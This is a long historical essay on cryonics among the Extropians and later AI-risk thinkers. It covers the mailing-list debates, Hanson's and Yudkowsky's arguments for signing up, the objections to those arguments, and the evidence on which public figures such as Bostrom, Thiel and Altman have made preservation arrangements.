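Some people on the list opposed cryonics. In March 1999, J. R. Molloy argued there that it was a mistake by the Extropians' own standards. They wanted to surpass human beings, so they should spend their money on increasing intelligence and creating better people, not on "dredging them up from the morgue". He reasoned that once science could revive a dead genius, it could also produce a greater one, so there would be no more reason to revive the old one than to rebuild a 1950 machine in 2050. He accused cryonicists of "entropic conceit", an insult among Extropians, who defined themselves by their opposition to entropy.

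Billy Brown, who expected to be frozen himself, replied that cryonics used less than a million dollars a year, none of it public money, and that most of the research went into preserving organs, which would be useful to ordinary medicine. He compared cryonics to an insurance policy and saw no moral difference between it and a heart transplant. He also argued that Molloy's logic implied everyone should shoot themselves at 75 to make room for the next generation.

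Brown made the stronger argument about money, and Molloy more or less conceded that so small a sum didn't matter. They disagreed more deeply about the movement's purpose. Molloy cared about how capable future minds would be, not whether any of them had once been Billy Brown. For Brown, the whole point was to survive as one of those minds. The principles didn't settle the question, because they called for both an unlimited lifespan and progress beyond humanity and didn't address the possibility that the two might conflict.

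Others had nothing against cryonics but hadn't signed up. In April 1999 a 31-year-old member named Mike said his reason was "pure laziness and/or stinginess". His rationalisation was that if he died in the next twenty years, it would probably be in a way that ruined his brain, and that a slower death would give him time to make arrangements. He expected to sign up within ten years if he had a wife and children to come back to.

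Jocelyn Brown, who was 28 and had been with Alcor since she was about 23, told Mike that she had been diagnosed with leukaemia at 13. She wrote that heart disease was a more likely cause of death than the accidents he had in mind, and that it would not necessarily destroy the brain. Life insurance might also be harder to get as he grew older. This last point is the most damaging to his plan, and she could have added that the illness that gave him warning would also lead an insurer to turn him down.

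### Requirement, norm or shared interest?

Some members thought signing up for cryonics should be a test of sincerity. In March 1999, den Otter, who often defended cryonics on the list, called it a "must" for any serious Extropian because it showed that a person was putting money behind the philosophy. He accepted only poverty as an excuse, and noted that the cheapest arrangements cost around $15,000. The following February, another post in favour of cryonics discussed the Singularity, the moment when greater-than-human intelligence would make the future impossible to predict. Its author worried that this could ruin cryonicists' plans, but thought it "no excuse for not signing up", since even the smallest chance was better than none.

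In *Who Will LIve?*, Scott Badger (1999) summed up a long discussion of cryonics among the Extropians. He reported that a clear majority of respondents favoured cryonics and thought it fully in keeping with Extropian principles. Several seemed to have signed up already. Badger had been advocating cryonics for more than a year but was only then doing the paperwork himself, a delay he blamed on money. He wondered how many members had signed up. Den Otter replied that he wondered too, and suggested a poll.

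Nobody needed a cryonics contract to join the institute, post to the list or call themselves an Extropian. Approval of cryonics was probably the norm, although Badger's majority may overstate the support, because people who find a subject tedious seldom reply to it. Members admired those who signed up but often postponed doing it themselves. Outsiders could easily miss how much cryonics mattered to some members. In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2000) listed "cryogenics" after nanotechnology and genetic modification among the many technologies the group wanted to hurry along.

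There is no known count of Extropians who signed up for cryonics. *An Exploratory Survey Examining the Familiarity with and Attitudes Toward Cryonic Preservation* (1998), which Badger published, drew its 517 responses from internet users in general. The Extropians' mailing list was at first open only to paying members, who were not allowed to pass messages on, and its first years have no public archive. When Eliezer Yudkowsky learned this in June 1999, aged 19, he protested in capital letters and brought up the burning of an ancient library. The surviving threads therefore come mostly from the later 1990s and after. They show what the more talkative members thought, but not whether the quieter members had signed up.

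### FM-2030

Fereidoun Esfandiary, the son of an Iranian diplomat, played basketball for Iran at the 1948 Olympics in London, then travelled through Europe to the United States for college. Alex Mar's profile of him in The Believer quotes his writing about the journey, in which he could not believe his eyes when he saw the Empire State Building and called Hollywood a "marvel-land". He became a novelist and then a futurist. In 1966 he was teaching a course called "New Concepts of the Human" at the New School for Social Research in New York, and in 1972 he described the transhuman as an evolutionary stage between human beings and whatever would follow them.

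He later changed his name to FM-2030, after the year he would turn 100. He expected that by then people would no longer have to die of old age. Boston, a friend who was making a film about him, quotes his line "So long as we are mortal, we are not free." More, who was over thirty years younger, drew on his work, and two of FM-2030's books are on the Extropian reading list. According to *The Subculture*, a draft chapter on the movement's history, FM-2030 was the Extropy Institute's third founding member.

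FM-2030 died of pancreatic cancer in New York on 8 July 2000, at the age of 69, and Alcor brought him to Arizona as patient A-1261. He is stored in liquid nitrogen and would turn 100 in October 2030. The patient in the photograph with More, whom Alcor froze in early 1991, was A-1268. If Alcor numbered its members in order, FM-2030 had signed up by early 1991, about a decade before he died. At the time he was telling audiences that death was on its way out. Signing up was consistent with that prediction, because it covered the possibility that death would be overcome later than he expected.

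### Hal Finney

Hal Finney was a programmer who helped to develop PGP, which brought strong encryption to ordinary users of email. CryptoCoinsNews names him among the experts who supplied technical detail in the list's debates about cryptography. He also took part in its debates on cryonics, including the one about Merkle's paper. When the pseudonymous Satoshi Nakamoto released Bitcoin in January 2009, Finney was probably the first other person to run it, and Nakamoto sent him ten coins in the first transfer between two people.

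Later that year Finney learned that he had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles but often leaves the mind intact. He wrote about it on LessWrong in October 2009. Most people with ALS decline a ventilator when they can no longer breathe unaided, but he hoped to accept one and keep writing software, and he later did both. By 2013 he was almost completely paralysed and was programming with an eye tracker, perhaps fifty times more slowly than before.

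Finney and his wife, Fran, had joined Alcor in the Extropians' early days, about twenty years before he died. His illness was the kind Mike had been counting on, slow and with plenty of notice. But it was the early contract that helped him, because few insurers would have sold him a policy after the diagnosis. He died on 28 August 2014 in Phoenix, a short drive from Alcor's operating room, so his body avoided the long journey that FM-2030's had to make.

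Max More was the head of Alcor at the time. He had become its chief executive in 2011, about twenty-five years after joining as a student, and was president until 2020, according to his biography on the Munk Debates site. He then became director of communications at Biostasis Technologies, another organisation in the field. More's work for cryonics began before he founded the Extropian movement and continued long after the Extropy Institute closed in 2006.

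### The list members who turned to AI risk

Four people from the list later became prominent in the debate about AI risk. As early as 1995, McClellan called Robin Hanson chief among the Extropian thinkers. Hanson was then working on markets in which people would bet on disputed ideas, and on what would happen to society if uploading became possible. In one of his surviving messages, from July 2001, Anders Sandberg forwarded a magazine item under the heading *Cryonics Over Dead Geeks' Bodies*. It was about a writer who had visited cryonics facilities expecting to find New Age believers among the clients, but found technology people. She thought this made sense because they had faith that enough money and engineering can solve almost any problem. Sandberg's only complaint was that she seemed a little dismissive of computer people.

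Nick Bostrom appears in later lists of notable members, such as the one that *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026) takes from Wikipedia. *A double feature on the Extropians* (Tabarrok, 2023) also names him, and reports that members were already debating the dangers of AI in 1996. Bostrom later wrote the movement's history in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). None of this shows that he or the others had signed up for cryonics in those years, and Molloy, who belonged to the same mailing list, wanted nothing to do with cryonics.

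Yudkowsky, the youngest of the four, was interested in the organisations as well as the ideas. On 1 September 1999, in *History of ExI and Foresight?* (Yudkowsky 1999), he asked the list who had founded the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute, how many people they started with, where the first money came from and what was in their charters. "I'm sure you can guess why I want to know," he added. The next year he and the Atkinses founded the Singularity Institute.

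## How did Hanson and Yudkowsky argue for signing up?

By the end of 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had shared the blog Overcoming Bias for two years and were using it to argue about AI. Yudkowsky thought an AI able to improve itself might quickly overtake the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Hanson expected slower change, spread across a whole economy. Yudkowsky's institute later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). On 12 December 2008, Hanson announced that they agreed on one large and unpopular claim about cryonics.

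### Hanson's case

The claim, in *We Agree* (2008), was that most people who died that day probably didn't have to. Hanson was an unlikely person to recommend a medical procedure. He is sceptical of most medicine, because people who get more of it don't seem to be healthier on average. He made an exception for cryonics, and his argument went roughly like this:

1. A body in liquid nitrogen hardly changes for thousands of years.
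2. Most people's brains stay intact until the rest of the body fails.
3. Freezing does a lot of damage, but it probably leaves the information that a brain scan would need.
4. Uploading from such a scan will probably become possible.
5. Somebody who has become an upload has survived.
6. So most people who die today could probably live on, if somebody froze them.

Hanson gives no argument that a person would survive as an uploaded mind, which he calls an "em". He jokes that we may just have to let the "prudes" who object to becoming ems die. He adds that patients might come back as ordinary humans if medicine learns to repair the damage.

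He described the claims about information and scanning as more likely than not, but didn't say whether he meant each of them or both together. If each had a 60 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of both would be 36 per cent. But he wrote that, by the usual calculations of health economics, cryonics was a good buy even at a 5 per cent chance of success for someone with a typical American income who expected to enjoy the future.

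Hanson also answered some practical worries. The future might not want to revive everybody, but he noted that only about a hundred people had been frozen, and that patients could invest money to pay for their own revival. People who dreaded waking up without their friends could sign up together. Storage organisations might fail, but he argued that more customers would make them cheaper and safer.

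One commenter thought that Hanson was contradicting himself, with too many patients for the future to revive and too few to keep the organisations in business. But ten thousand patients might be enough to keep a storage company solvent and still be trivial beside a population of billions. The commenter's stronger objection was that reviving a frozen patient is harder than keeping a living one alive, so medicine will probably stop people dying before it can bring anyone back. People would then stop signing up, and the organisations would have to look after their patients with the money they already had until revival was possible. Hanson's argument about investment answers this objection only if the money and its trustees last.

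Another commenter doubted that cryonics teams were skilled enough. The commenter pointed out that a trainee surgeon performs many operations under supervision, whereas all the cryonics teams in the world had frozen about a hundred people, with no formal certification. The commenter also worried that brains begin to degenerate within minutes of losing oxygen. The cat experiments that Merkle cited make the delay look less hopeless, but Hanson assumed competent preservation and had no reply to the point about training. The commenter still concluded that a person had nothing to lose by trying.

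### Does freezing erase a person?

Yudkowsky's companion piece, *You Only Live Twice* (2008), argues the case in more detail. Using the information-theoretic view of death, he argues that cryonics probably doesn't destroy the information that matters. He adds that whatever makes someone the same person after a night's sleep would also survive a successful revival, and that a future able to revive people may well be worth living in. Since signing up is cheap, he concludes that readers should do it immediately.

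Yudkowsky supports the claim about information by comparing the brain to a hard drive. Writing zeros over a drive makes it useless to its owner, but a specialist with a strong enough microscope might still see which zeros had replaced ones. He says anyone who wants to keep a secret from all possible future technology should burn the drive with thermite. Pumping a person full of cryoprotectant and cooling them slowly, he writes, "is not a secure way to erase a person".

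A reader objected that Yudkowsky was wrong about hard drives, because the microscope can show that old ones and zeros were there but not the order in which they were written, and scanning a single disk would take over a year. This weakens the analogy, since a damaged brain might likewise keep many traces of its old structure but lose the arrangement that gave them meaning. The argument also has a gap, because a method that isn't certain to destroy information may still be likely to. A house fire isn't a secure way to destroy a diary, for example, but nobody would count on being able to read the diary afterwards.

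Another reader asked for positive evidence that the information survives death and freezing, and isn't held in some volatile state that vanishes when the brain stops. Without it, the reader wrote, the argument amounted to "you can't prove it won't work." Years later, someone replied with the example of deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, in which surgeons cool a patient and temporarily stop the circulation. The patients wake up as themselves, so whatever makes them who they are doesn't depend on continuous brain activity. That is a good answer to the worry about volatile states. But as the next commenter pointed out, a few minutes of refrigeration is very different from years at a temperature that requires toxic antifreeze, and the surgery provides no evidence about the damage this causes.

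The argument about evidence resumed in April 2009, when Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that his girlfriend's grandfather had died on a treadmill (*This Didn't Have To Happen*, 2009). A commenter, thomblake, said that there was virtually no evidence that cryonics worked, and that somebody on the street would happily sell him an immortality potion for five dollars.

Another commenter compared this to refusing to board a plane until it has landed in France, since nobody should expect a revival yet even if cryonics works. Thomblake answered that he was refusing to board until any plane had landed anywhere. Someone replied that he was like a man who had checked the Wright brothers' calculations and found them correct, but would rather let a tiger eat him than try their prototype.

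The defenders were right about the missing revivals, but the tiger story assumes that somebody has checked the calculations. When asked what would persuade him short of reviving a human, thomblake said he would accept a revived dolphin. A commenter called Jack suggested more modest evidence, such as better results from freezing and reviving other animals. Researchers can also examine preserved brains under a microscope before anyone is revived.

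The record on that kind of evidence has disappointed even sympathetic experts. The neuroscientist Ken Hayworth, a former Alcor member, calls the idea of cryonics "kind of brilliant", but says in the interview *Verifiable brain preservation* that to his knowledge nobody has demonstrated even a remotely good job of preserving a brain. Inside Science quotes the neuroscientist Michael Hendricks, who says dead tissue might keep the features that matter but thinks this is "certainly not happening now". Hanson and Yudkowsky both relied on the claim that freezing probably keeps the information. Hayworth and Hendricks show that this claim was a judgment about an experiment that nobody had properly done, though they don't show that the information is gone.

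### Atoms and copies

Many people who could accept all this still suspect that the person who woke up would be someone else. Yudkowsky first points out that you don't have to be a patternist to sign up, because future doctors could read the information off your brain and put the same atoms back in their old places. He then argues that the idea of "the same atoms" makes no sense. In quantum mechanics, particles of the same kind have no individual identities, so there is no fact about which is which, not even one we can't detect. A person therefore can't consist of particular atoms.

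He also makes a more abstract argument, that nobody should be able to change who you are without changing any observable fact about you. If the revived patient matches the original in every respect anyone could check, he thinks no difference remains that could make the patient someone else.

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, was not persuaded. Answering Hanson's challenge on Econlib (2008), he put his chance of being physically revived below one in a billion and said that even an accurate copy of him "just doesn't count". The argument went on for years, and in a discussion on Econlib (2009), one reader asked who would care whether a brain emulation was the "real" Robin Hanson if it thought, spoke and wrote like him. But Caplan was asking whether he would be there to experience anything, not whether other people would be content with the copy.

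A better reply is that Caplan had combined the question of whether cryonics is technically feasible with separate questions about uploading and identity. *Cryonics as something else*, an essay on the advocacy site biostasis.com, argues that his dispute with Hanson was about the latter, which have little to do with feasibility. People don't usually debate such metaphysical questions before surgery. Fight Aging!'s *The Masses Who Don't Have To Die* (2008), a response to Hanson, prefers repair to uploading because it favours theories on which survival requires continuity, but it still endorses cryonics. Caplan's objection therefore depends on his one-in-a-billion figure for repair, which he would need to argue for.

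Yudkowsky's argument from physics also proves less than he seems to want. It rules out the view that you are a particular set of atoms, but not the view that you are a continuous physical process, which a scan and a reconstruction might end. Even people close to his way of thinking have hesitated over this. *My attitude towards death* (2022) describes puzzlement about what it would mean to "find myself" as one of many copies, a confusion that Yudkowsky has explored too, and a strong preference for an upload that leaves the original brain intact. For someone who would otherwise be cremated, though, such doubts are a reason to lower the estimated odds of survival, not to refuse cryonics.

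### A future worth waking up in

Yudkowsky bases his case for a better future partly on history. He argues that the Middle Ages were worse than the present, and that societies no longer accept infant death and slavery as part of the natural order. He hopes they will also stop accepting death. When old people say they are tired and don't want to be old forever, he answers that reversing ageing would be almost trivial by comparison for any technology able to revive a cryonics patient.

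He could have added that patients wake up only if somebody has the means and the wish to revive them. This rules out waking up in many of the worst futures, including every one in which humanity has died out, but not in all of them. One reader of *You Only Live Twice* wrote that even a small chance of waking up somewhere horrible was enough to put them off. In the 2009 thread, Jack worried that people in the far future might have repugnant values or no interest in their mentally inferior ancestors. Nick Tarleton replied that "future persons" are not a single agent, and that one person willing to revive you is enough. That eases the worry that nobody would bother, but it also means that one person with bad motives would be enough.

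Some people wanted company more than they wanted a good future. Hanson's advice to sign up together with your loved ones is sensible, but it only works if they agree. Alicorn, a frequent commenter on LessWrong, couldn't persuade her friends to sign up, so she asked whether anyone already signed up wanted to be her friend. Michael Vassar offered to spend at least one human lifetime trying to be the best friend he could if she would pay for his preservation, because he was spending his own budget on existential risk. She found the offer disturbing and noted that nobody could enforce it.

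Yudkowsky insists that wanting to live this way isn't selfish, and that most people who sign up wish everybody would. A reader tested this in 2009 by asking whether it was all right to be an organ donor instead. Yudkowsky said it would depend on how many lives an average donor saves, and that he wouldn't accept the excuse if the figure was 0.1. Someone found hospitals claiming 3.75, though they were probably counting only donors whose organs doctors recover. Another commenter asked whether any figure would make Yudkowsky himself switch. He said probably not, because somebody had to lead the way to a world where people could do both, and because there was some chance that his brain would be wanted for something interesting "Before It's Over". The second reason mattered more to him, but few other people could use it.

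### Yehuda

Yudkowsky had been angry about death since his Extropian days. When Sasha Chislenko, another transhumanist, died in May 2000, Yudkowsky wrote to the list that the death "was not necessary" and that he hoped it would be among the last. In December 2001, he wrote that all four of his grandparents were alive and that he fully intended to keep it that way. He added that 150,000 people die every day, each as real as the parents other members were mourning.

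Yudkowsky's younger brother, Yehuda, died in 2004 at the age of nineteen, according to Encyclopedia.pub. Carlsmith's *Deep atheism and AI risk* quotes at length from what Yudkowsky wrote about the death. Yudkowsky said he never felt a moment of disbelief at the news, because he already knew what kind of universe he lived in. His religious family had to understand how a benevolent God could have allowed it, but he thought the universe was neither good nor evil. He rejected the usual consolations that Yehuda had "passed on" or was resting in peace, and wrote that his brother "was absolutely annihilated". With no God to be angry at, he wrote, he was angry at the way things are.

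In another passage, he compares death tolls with the worldwide rate of 1.8 deaths a second. The attack on the World Trade Center killed as many people as die in half an hour. All the cryonics organisations together had preserved about a hundred people, as many as die in one minute. He adds that twenty thousand people had died while he was writing the essay.

Jeff Kaufman quotes that passage in *Not Very Anti-Death* (2012) and disagrees with it. He thinks a death is bad because it hurts the people left behind and takes away whatever joy the dead person would have had. But if the Earth can support only so many people, a world without death has as many people alive at any time as one where people die and others are born. It would have more old friendships, more mastery and far fewer children. Ending death would then be good only to the extent that a year of a long life is better than a year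 of a short one.

Yudkowsky would presumably reply that people aren't interchangeable. In *You Only Live Twice*, he tells the reader that if they let themselves die, people not yet born will be sad for "the irreplaceable thing that was lost". Kaufman counts only the grief and the missing joy as part of that loss, and neither man gives an argument that should persuade the other. By then Yudkowsky had also given up hope for his grandparents. After asking his readers to live, he wrote that his brother "didn't" and his grandparents "won't".

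### Normal people in Florida

*Normal Cryonics* (2010) describes a gathering in Florida from which Yudkowsky returned in January 2010. Older cryonicists had paid for younger ones to come and meet them. About a third of those attending were women, which astonished him after years of transhumanist and libertarian conferences. About a quarter worked with computers, another quarter in science, and 15 per cent in music or entertainment. There were couples who had signed up together, and children whose parents had signed them up at birth. He thought most of the younger people had signed up because it was the obvious thing to do, and seeing this reminded him painfully of his brother.

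Yudkowsky wrote that the gathering was like a glimpse of the world in a thought experiment he had been meaning to publish, the **conformity reversal test**. In that world, everybody is routinely signed up for cryonics, including everyone at your office, and you can save $300 a year by unchecking a box and facing your colleagues' stares. Yudkowsky expects that you wouldn't. He infers that if you would stay signed up there but won't sign up in the real world, you are following the crowd in both places. Hanson had raised the question more briefly in July 2008, when he asked the economist Arnold Kling on Econlib whether Kling was "conforming or diverging" by not signing up.

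Anyone who admits that they would leave the box checked can't also say that they refuse cryonics only because they have weighed the evidence. But the test can't show which of the two customs is right. An office where everyone paid $300 a year for prayers for the dead would probably have few dissenters too, and that wouldn't be evidence that the prayers work.

The two worlds also differ in more than custom. Yudkowsky admits that cryonics would be much cheaper if everybody had it, perhaps $30 a year, and asks the reader to ignore this. But the organisations would also be richer and more stable, hospitals would have practised the procedure millions of times, and your friends would be coming with you. Hanson had promised that scale would bring these improvements. A person could sensibly stay signed up under those conditions but decline to sign up under the present ones.

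Yudkowsky also claims that a world with universal cryonics would be stable, whereas rational argument could disrupt a world without it. This assumes that the rational arguments all favor cryonics. The world without universal cryonics has been very stable so far.

Yudkowsky ends by writing that if you can afford children, you can afford to sign them up for cryonics, and if you don't, "you are a lousy parent". He isn't sure that signing them up matters more than a home without lead paint, but he is sure that it matters more than going to restaurants. His argument is that parents owe their children any affordable protection from death, and that cryonics is one that nearly all parents in rich countries could pay for. Most parents would accept that duty but dispute that cryonics protects anybody, and the children in Florida aren't evidence that it does. A parent who doesn't buy a smoke alarm is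 careless because smoke alarms are known to work. Yudkowsky could reply that even a modest chance is worth the price of some restaurant meals, but a parent who sincerely puts the chance near zero has at worst made an error of judgment, and he is accusing them of something worse.

The price also varies more than Yudkowsky suggests. In 2008, he was paying $120 a year to the Cryonics Institute and $180 for life insurance, which together make the $300 in his test. A healthy 40-year-old man who read *Normal Cryonics* was quoted $1,900 a year for permanent insurance. Another reader concluded that people should sign up early. About 1,400 people had signed up in 2008, and Yudkowsky supposed that at most a quarter of them had done so for systematically rational reasons. Because he thought the decision was so easy, he considered that quarter, about 350 people, a generous upper limit on how many people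 on Earth could reliably get such easy questions right.

### Why do people refuse?

Yudkowsky mostly argued with people who refused cryonics, while Hanson tried to explain why they refused. Marginal Revolution's *Why isn’t cryonics more popular?* (2004) quotes his theory that people pay for medical treatment largely to show loyalty. A family that insists on one more operation shows that it cares, whether or not the operation helps. That would explain why people spend so much on medicine of little value and take so little interest in which doctors are any good. On this theory, cryonics sends the wrong signal, because people buy it for themselves and, if it works, it takes them to an alien society where they can do little for the people they left behind.

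The theory fits a pattern that cryonicists know well, in which husbands and especially wives are hostile to their spouses' cryonics plans. Hanson's wife, Peggy, who works in a hospice, dislikes his plans. The theory also suggests changing how cryonics is sold. A commenter on *Normal Cryonics* had heard that life insurance once repelled people as a gamble on death, until salesmen presented it as a way to protect the family. The commenter wondered whether cryonics could be sold with the question "Don't you want to see your parents again?"

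A critic in The New Atlantis thought Hanson was overlooking something simpler, the tension between being a husband and father and wanting to live again with or without his wife and children. On this view, a wife who objects has understood the plan correctly. The criticism is partly fair, but a widower who remarries also goes on without his first wife, and few people think he is wrong to do so.

Hanson's other explanation uses a distinction from psychology. People tend to think about distant things in broad, idealistic terms, which he calls far mode, and about things close at hand in practical detail, which he calls near mode. Revival is remote in time and seems unlikely, so people react to what cryonics stands for without asking what the insurance costs. A critic in The New Atlantis applied the same argument to Hanson, writing that widespread, successful cryonics is itself a very distant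 prospect and that far thinking was inhibiting his own analysis. Hanson could point to his calculations about income and price as near-mode thinking, although the 5 per cent figure he used in them was a guess about the far future.

Steve Harris, a physician who had been with Alcor since 1987, argued in a comment on *Normal Cryonics* that the real obstacle to signing up was the "creep factor" of thinking about cryonics in detail. Yudkowsky had blamed the paperwork for much of the delay, but Harris replied that plenty of people manage to do their own taxes. Someone arranging a funeral can picture a comfortable casket and kind speeches, while someone signing up for cryonics has to spend hours making choices about what will happen to their own severed head. Harris had dissected corpses for most of a year and already believed in cryonics, but he still felt strong resistance when he came to sign.

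He told two stories about this. The magazine *Omni* once ran an essay contest on "Why I Want To Be Cryonically Suspended", with a free Alcor membership as the prize, and the young man who won couldn't bring himself to accept it. The science fiction writer Frederik Pohl, who had written a novel about cryonics, told an organisation that the chance wasn't worth the expense, so it offered to freeze him for free. After much prodding, Pohl admitted that the expense had never been the real reason.

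Some readers were baffled, since people often write wills and choose burial plots. Others thought Harris had underestimated how much the paperwork deters people. One listed sixteen steps between first interest and a finished contract, and a reader in Britain said he would probably have signed up already if it were as simple as getting a mortgage. Harris and these critics may both be right, but only Harris's explanation accounts for Pohl, who didn't have to pay.

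His account also fits a puzzle that Hanson raised later. In *Cryonics Chances*, Hanson reports that about 30 per cent of his followers and 10 per cent of his undergraduates say that cryonics makes sense for them, yet only about 4,000 people in the world have signed up. Supposing that 5 per cent of humanity agrees, he calculates that sign-ups fall short by a factor of about 10,000, though his figures give 100,000. People who already approve of cryonics don't need an argument that it makes sense, and Hanson has tried offering them a reward. According to *Robin Hanson’s Cryonics Hour*, anyone who has newly signed up can have an hour's conversation with him on any subject.

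Both men treated refusal as a mistake that needed explaining. So did an Alcor member who commented on *You Only Live Twice*, predicting that almost everyone who turned down cryonics would accept a painful and expensive cancer treatment with a 20 per cent chance of survival and poor health afterwards. Other readers asked why anyone would accept such a treatment. In *Would You Like Another Plate of This?*, the veteran cryonicist Mike Darwin describes a real one, radical neck surgery for advanced cancer of the kind the film critic Roger Ebert had. It gives about a 5 per cent chance of living more than five years, and Darwin says the vast majority of patients refuse it. Hanson thought cryonics was worth buying at a 5 per cent chance of success. The comparison isn't exact, because surgery hurts and cryonics doesn't, but the surgery is known to work for a few people. Darwin wasn't surprised that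 the public turned down something unproven, expensive and, to many, disgusting.

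## Which AI-risk thinkers have signed up, and how do we know?

Many people have argued publicly for cryonics without having a contract, and outsiders can't look up who has one. Alcor names only patients who are not confidential, and living members mostly decide for themselves whether to tell anyone. The evidence about well-known people in the AI-risk debate therefore ranges from a man's account of his own insurance policy to a page on a cryonics wiki.

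### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Yudkowsky's case is the best documented. In 2008 he named his provider, the Cryonics Institute, in *You Only Live Twice* and told a reader in the comments that he had $250,000 of life insurance. That would have covered Alcor, which he thought needed about $120,000, but because he was young he chose the cheaper institute, which needed only $50,000. This shows that he had a funded contract then and gives good reason to presume that he still has one, though people do change providers and let policies lapse.

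More recently, Hanson called himself a "cryonics patient customer" in *Cryonics*, an episode of Minds Almost Meeting, the podcast he hosts with the philosopher Agnes Callard. He had just come back from a meeting of cryonicists in Miami. He hopes to return as an upload, because he expects that to be the first workable form of revival. Repairing his body might take much longer, and he worries that the organisation looking after him could fail in the meantime.

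Hanson is largely a sceptic about AI risk. He and Yudkowsky agreed about cryonics during their dispute about AI, so a cryonics contract is a poor guide to someone's views on AI risk.

### Three researchers in Oxford

In June 2013 the British press reported that three researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute had signed up for cryonics. According to *Academics at Oxford University pay to be cryogenically preserved* (Saul 2013, *The Independent*), Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg had chosen Alcor and would have only their heads preserved. Stuart Armstrong had chosen the Cryonics Institute, which would preserve his whole body. They were paying through life insurance, at up to £45 a month. These were private arrangements, and nobody at their Oxford college was doing research on cryonics.

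The *Daily Mail* gave the same names and the same two organisations. Its story survives in a copy that a reader forwarded to the Extropian list's successor (Leonard 2013, *Nick Bostrom, Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong to be frozen after death*). Both papers seem to have been following the *Sunday Times*, so they count as a single report, though a fairly good one because it quotes all three men.

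Armstrong gave the most detail. He paid £25 a month, which he called "a good bet" and much cheaper than joining a gym, which is how most people try to live longer. The comparison works only on price, since there is good evidence that exercise lengthens lives and no such evidence for cryonics. His wife was heavily pregnant, and he planned to take out a policy for the baby too. Yudkowsky thought any decent parent should do the same.

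Bostrom's reason was more cautious. He pointed out that people in 1913 would have failed to foresee much about the present. The less sure you are about the future, the more sense it makes to "keep your options alive", which for him meant preserving as much as possible of the information in his brain. This reasoning holds even if revival is unlikely, as long as nobody can rule it out and the premium is small. In the quoted remarks he explains his decision but doesn't mention a contract, so we depend on newspapers for the claim that he has one.

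The evidence for Sandberg is firmer because he gave a separate interview a few years later. In Voxweb's *A remedy against dying*, he calls dying peacefully in his sleep a nightmare and says he would prefer a slow illness that left him time to book a ticket to Arizona.

### Kurzweil, Goertzel and Minsky

Wikipedia's *List of people who arranged for cryonics* names 38 living people and 22 dead ones, and the quality of its evidence is very uneven. Yudkowsky's entry cites his own post. Drexler's cites a 2012 book by James Miller, which fits the magazine report from 2000 that Drexler was a client. The entry for Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the idea of the Singularity, cites a *Wired* article from 2002. Kurzweil may well have signed up, but an article that old can't establish that he is still a member.

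Ben Goertzel is not on the list. He wrote about the Extropians' enthusiasms in 2000, but that is not evidence that he has a cryonics contract. His absence is only weak evidence that he doesn't have one, because the list also omits Armstrong, who had told the press what he paid each month for cryonics.

Wikipedia lists Marvin Minsky, who died in 2016, among the people cryonicists have preserved, but its only reference is a page on a cryonics wiki. The claim is plausible because Minsky had advocated cryonics for decades and belonged to Alcor's scientific advisory board. Alcor keeps some patients confidential, so even if its published names didn't include him, that wouldn't show he wasn't preserved. His preservation is a rumour until Alcor or his family confirms it. The evidence is better for Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist who helped to encrypt web traffic and later turned to the risks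 of AI. Wikipedia cites an obituary in *The Wall Street Journal* for his preservation in 2022.

Yudkowsky's experience suggests that we can't assume a keen advocate of cryonics has signed up. In 2008 he knew more people planning to sign up "Real Soon Now" than people who had done it. In *Normal Cryonics* he guessed that at most one in ten of those who "get" cryonics complete the paperwork. If he is even roughly right, an enthusiast about whom we know nothing else has probably not signed up. Kurzweil, Goertzel and Minsky therefore don't belong in a count of confirmed members.

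### Thiel's contract

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was an important early backer of the Singularity Institute. The *Telegraph* reported in 2014 that he had signed up with Alcor, and in May 2023 he confirmed that he was signed up in an interview for the journalist Bari Weiss's podcast. *Billionaire Peter Thiel says he's signed up to be cryogenically preserved* (Mollman, 2023) quotes him as saying that he thought of it "more as an ideological statement" and didn't necessarily expect it to work. When Weiss asked whether he had signed up anyone he loved, he said he was not convinced it works, but that people ought to be trying such things.

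His answer makes it harder to treat a contract as a measure of belief. Hanson says on his podcast that about as many people pay a similar price to have their ashes sent into space as pay for cryonics. He calls the space burials a symbolic gesture because nobody expects them to bring anyone back. Thiel's contract seems to lie somewhere between that gesture and Armstrong's good bet. It fits what Thiel wrote in 2009, that he stood against "the ideology of the inevitability of the death of every individual".

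### Altman's deposit

Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, is often mentioned alongside Thiel, but in 2018 he bought only a place on a waiting list. MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is “100 percent fatal”* (2018) reported that he was one of 25 people who had each paid Nectome, a brain-preservation company, $10,000 to join its list. He told the magazine, "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud."

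Nectome planned to put terminally ill customers under general anaesthesia, connect them to a heart-lung machine and pump embalming chemicals into their neck arteries while they were still alive. The procedure would kill them, and the company hoped California's assisted-dying law would cover it. The company was counting on uploading rather than reviving the fixed tissue.

The deposit was fully refundable, and Nectome had nothing to sell yet. If Altman had died suddenly the following week, the company would have owed only a refund. A signed-up member of Alcor has a funded contract that covers sudden death, even if the team arrives late. Altman was also a leading figure at Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had invested $120,000 in Nectome, and Nectome was using the waiting list to test demand shortly before it pitched to investors. He may have paid the deposit because he sincerely wanted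 to be preserved, as a favour to a young company, or for some of both reasons.

By 2023 Altman had put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, a company that aims to add ten years to healthy life. That is 18,000 times what he paid Nectome, and a better guide to where he expects results. The older Nectome story still circulates. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Among 25 People on Waitlist for 'Fatal' Brain Preservation* retells it and identifies Altman as OpenAI's chief executive, and its headline could easily make a reader think he had just joined.

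### What became of Nectome

Nectome lost its link with MIT because of the article. Edward Boyden's laboratory there had been spending about a third of the company's $960,000 federal grant, but the MIT Media Lab ended the arrangement within weeks, as Korosec (2018) reported in *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup*.

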